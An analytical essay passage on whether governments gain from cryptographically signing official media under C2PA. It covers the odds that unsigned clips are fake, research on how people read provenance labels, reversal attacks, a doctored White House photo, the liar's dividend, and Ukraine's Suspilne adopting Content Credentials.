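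Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 clips are circulating that look like official videos of the president. Half are fake, and the press office signed all 500 genuine ones. No forger has the office's key, so none of the fakes carries its signature. If 90% of the genuine clips have lost their signatures in circulation, 450 of them are unsigned too. Of the 950 unsigned clips, 500 are fake, so when a citizen finds that a clip has no signature, the chance that it is fake rises from 50% to about 53%.

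If only 5% of the genuine copies lose their signatures, 25 are unsigned, so 500 of the 525 unsigned clips, or about 95%, are fake.

The chance that an unsigned clip is fake is p / (p + (1 − p)u), where p is the share of all clips that are fake and u is the share of genuine clips with no signature. Both incomplete signing and the stripping of signatures raise u. If the office signs half its videos and 5% of the signed copies lose their signatures, u is 52.5%.

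| Genuine clips with no signature (u) | Chance that an unsigned clip is fake, if half of all clips are fake | The same, if 1 clip in 20 is fake |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 6% |
| 52.5% | 66% | 9% |
| 5% | 95% | 51% |

The last column matters because fakes may make up far less than half of all clips. If 1 clip in 20 is fake and a platform labels every unsigned clip "probably fake", about half of those labels will be wrong, even if nearly all genuine clips are signed and intact. Nobody knows the true share. *What's the harm?* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports that AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of what the charity checks. But fact-checkers look for doubtful material, so the share among everything people watch is presumably much lower.

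A missing signature helps identify a fake only if nearly all official communications are signed and the signatures survive copying. Neither is true today, because the public bodies that have tried signing have signed only part of their output, and social platforms usually strip the manifest, which contains the signature. *AI Disinformation Spreading in Ukraine* (2026), by the Japanese technology writer Nobuyoshi Kodera, lists what broadcasters need to do to adopt C2PA, including measuring how many credentials survive their own production process. A government would also need to measure how many survive on social media before telling people to distrust unsigned clips.

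Stripping does much less to weaken a valid signature as evidence that a clip is genuine. Even when 90% of the genuine copies have lost their signatures, the 50 clips that are still signed are all genuine. A government can tell people from the first day that a signed clip is official, but it may have to wait many years before it can also tell them that an unsigned clip isn't.

### How people read the labels

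Few people will do this arithmetic, so it matters how they react to labels. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 595 people in the US and UK. It tested how provenance information changed their trust in pictures and videos on social media, and how accurate they thought them. Participants often trusted deceptive content less once they could see its history, especially when the history showed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance information was incomplete or invalid, some participants stopped believing honest content.

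Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of a picture's provenance record with the credibility of the picture itself. Andy Parsons, a co-author, leads the Content Authenticity Initiative, so hostility to the technology is unlikely to explain the unfavourable part of the result. The result suggests that failures like the one in Arizona, where a genuine official photograph stopped validating, would reduce readers' trust in the office.

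The closest evidence on unlabeled content comes from news headlines. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed headlines to 5,271 Americans recruited online. When some false headlines carried a fact-checker's warning, people rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing and found the same pattern. The pattern disappeared, and slightly reversed, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified.

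An official signature is more like the "verified" mark than the warning, so signing may make people slightly warier of unsigned clips. That would help against fakes but hurt genuine clips that have lost their manifests. The effect was found for false headlines, though, so it doesn't show how much trust genuine unlabelled material would lose. Unlike a signature, the "verified" mark also meant that a headline was true. Neither experiment tested a government as the signer, and people's reactions to a label naming a president's office would probably depend on what they thought of the president.

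Young and colleagues expect people to grow warier of files without provenance data as they get used to seeing it, and they worry about witnesses who film human rights abuses without any tool for signing. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that software that uses C2PA data to gauge trust may also count its absence against a file.

### Making genuine footage look fake

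Some attackers will exploit these reactions. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attack for one that makes authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic.

In one example, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to fill in or erase a trivial detail. The attacker doesn't need to steal a key, because the tool signs the new file and accurately records in its manifest that AI modified part of it. A crude checker then detects the tool's watermark and labels the picture for the public as AI-generated or AI-modified. If the photograph showed a president meeting a foreign leader, the attacker could circulate the retouched copy as proof that the meeting never happened.

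Young and colleagues propose that the checker show a small copy of the original and mark the region that changed, so viewers can see how little the edit mattered. This works for people who open the details, but it wouldn't help much on platforms like TikTok and X, which use credentials only to flag AI content.

To make an AI image look authentic, an attacker could strip its marks, take a screenshot, add an assertion that a camera took it, and sign the result with a certificate stolen from a device. A validator with an up-to-date trust list would reject the file if someone had reported the theft. A press office is better protected against this attack than a news photographer because a stolen camera certificate doesn't carry the office's name, but it has no such advantage against the trivial AI edit.

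### When a government signs something false

On January 22, 2026, the White House posted on X a photograph in which Nekima Levy Armstrong, a lawyer and activist, appeared to be sobbing. Federal agents had arrested her over a protest at a church in St Paul, Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, had already posted a version of the photograph in which Levy Armstrong's face was calm. *The Guardian* and other news organisations reported that the White House's version was altered. The White House responded by pointing to a post in which one of its communications officials had written that "the memes will continue".

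If the White House had signed its version, the picture would have passed every check. Nemecek and colleagues note that C2PA's rules would not have required the manifest to mention any use of AI. A "verified" badge might have made the false picture more convincing, given how readily Feng's participants confused the record with the picture. Kherraz (2025) warns in *On-Device Watermarking* that authoritarian governments could use C2PA to spread propaganda. In its own analysis of possible harms, quoted by World Privacy Forum, the coalition acknowledges that state actors might misuse the system.

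The best reply is that a government can already post a falsehood on its official account, where everyone will know who posted it. A signature adds proof of authorship that outlasts the post. That would have added little in this case, because both versions were on official accounts and journalists could compare them within hours. It would have mattered more if the White House had deleted the picture and denied posting it. A label reading "Released by the White House" would be accurate even for a doctored photograph, but "authentic" would not.

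### Disowning a genuine recording

A politician caught on tape can call the tape a deepfake. The benefit of doing so, known as the liar's dividend, requires only that the public knows deepfakes exist. PoliticsHome's *How AI generated video threatens democracy* notes that Donald Trump tried something similar in 2017. *The New York Times* reported that year that he had privately questioned whether the *Access Hollywood* recording was authentic, although he had apologised for it in 2016.

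An opinion article in The Hill on the war in Ukraine presented provenance tools as one answer to the liar's dividend. These tools work well for recordings that an office has signed, but they give a politician a new excuse for dismissing a leaked one, because the politician can say that every genuine video from the office carries a signature and this one doesn't.

The excuse is a bad argument. A guest who secretly films a minister at dinner can't get the ministry's signature, so all genuine leaks are unsigned. In the formula above, u is 100%, and the missing signature doesn't change the chance that the recording is fake. But the excuse sounds reasonable, and it will sound more reasonable if the government has spent years teaching people to look for signatures.

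*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults were given stories about real political scandals, with hypothetical responses from the politicians. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The claim worked against written reports but was largely ineffective against video. This is only partly reassuring, because the surveys were done before convincing AI video was widely available, and none tested an excuse based on a missing signature.

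Signatures would not help the public identify fake leaks either. In October 2023 an account on X posted what seemed to be audio of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, abusing his staff. Byline Times (2023) reported that a journalist at a national newspaper shared it as real before anyone had confirmed that it was fake, and that a socialist website ran a story about Labour's failure to deny it. Signing everything it published would not have helped Labour disprove the recording.

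The best reply to this objection is that a government can state exactly what it signs, such as every video on its own channels after a certain date, and make clear that a missing signature is not evidence of whether other people's recordings are real. Journalists could then quote that policy to any minister who dismissed a real recording as fake because it was unsigned. This would help, but it relies on journalists to correct the denial after it has spread. This objection to signing is the most serious one because the officials who gain most from the confusion may also write the policy.

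### People who distrust the government

Kherraz argues that a government's signature helps, at best, people who already trust the government, because a sceptic may believe a signed image is AI-generated anyway. He considers C2PA alone only a minor improvement over checking which website hosts the image.

A signature can help a sceptic check whether the government released a video, but it won't persuade them that the video is honest. Sceptics often have reason to check. Someone who believes nothing the interior ministry says still needs to know whether it really announced a curfew, and an opposition politician who wants to attack a statement needs to know that it's real. They can check the signature without relying on the ministry, using a tool made by someone else, but only if they trust that tool and the authority that issued the certificate.

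Kherraz's own solution is a chip in every camera that signs what the sensor records, so that viewers could rely on the hardware instead of the publisher. That would be better evidence for a sceptic if it worked, but Nikon's signed picture of a pug flying an airliner shows how hard it is to get right. Kherraz also acknowledges that if each camera has its own key, a hostile regime could identify a photographer by collecting pictures signed with the same key.

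### What journalists and fact-checkers gain

Most citizens will never use a tool to check a file's signature. A newsroom can check a file once and tell all its readers the result, so the case for signing depends largely on newsrooms and fact-checkers.

In April 2022 a fake BBC report, with the broadcaster's logo, blamed Ukraine for a missile attack on a railway station in Donbas that killed 57 people. "The only thing we could do was tweet denials," Laura Ellis, the BBC's head of technology forecasting, told IBC, a broadcasting trade show that also publishes industry news. A signature would at least have let any newsroom that received a copy of the denial confirm that it came from the BBC.

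Signatures save time mostly on genuine material. If a newsroom receives an evacuation order as a forwarded video at three in the morning, a valid signature lets the editor broadcast it without waiting for a press officer to answer the phone. The editor still has to call about a video that has no signature.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, launched a beta version of Content Credentials in July 2026. It cites the war as a main reason, because Ukrainians face disinformation that includes manipulated images, and AI can now produce realistic ones quickly. Suspilne wants its audience to be able to tell its work from synthetic content, and hopes that showing where its pictures come from will build trust. Its partners say signing also helps with EU rules on labelling AI content.

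Readers of Suspilne's website can click a "cr" mark to see where a picture came from and how it was edited. The project is small so far and covers photographs, with audio and video to follow. BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, paid for two cameras that can sign photographs. The charity's money came from Britain's Foreign Office, according to CEETV's *Providing Ukrainian audiences with content they can trust* (2026).

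BBC Media Action says the system lets audiences distinguish Suspilne's content from deepfakes, but this works only for copies that keep their credentials. The signature is most useful when a foreign newsroom receives a Suspilne photograph from another source. Suspilne is editorially independent of the Ukrainian government, so some people who would dismiss a ministry's signature may accept the broadcaster's.

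On November 30, 2026, during a House of Lords debate on an elections bill, the British government rejected calls to ban deepfakes of politicians, saying there is no "reliable" way to tell what is real online (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*). If detection is too unreliable to support a ban, the case for marking genuine material is stronger. Quinn (2025) makes this case for the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, arguing that it is easier to prove what's real than to detect what's fake.

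But signing wouldn't have exposed one of the fakes that peers cited in the debate, a video in which George Freeman, a Conservative MP, appeared to announce that he was defecting to Reform UK. Freeman reported it to the police, who said it didn't meet the legal test for a crime.

A signature also makes it harder for a government to deny its own statements. If a minister promises in a signed video not to raise a tax, raises it, and then calls the clip a deepfake, any journalist with a copy can refute the minister in seconds by checking the signature. The minister's only technical defence is to claim that somebody stole the ministry's key, which would cast doubt on everything else the ministry had signed with it. Some ministers may see the difficulty of denying a signed statement as a reason not to sign at all.
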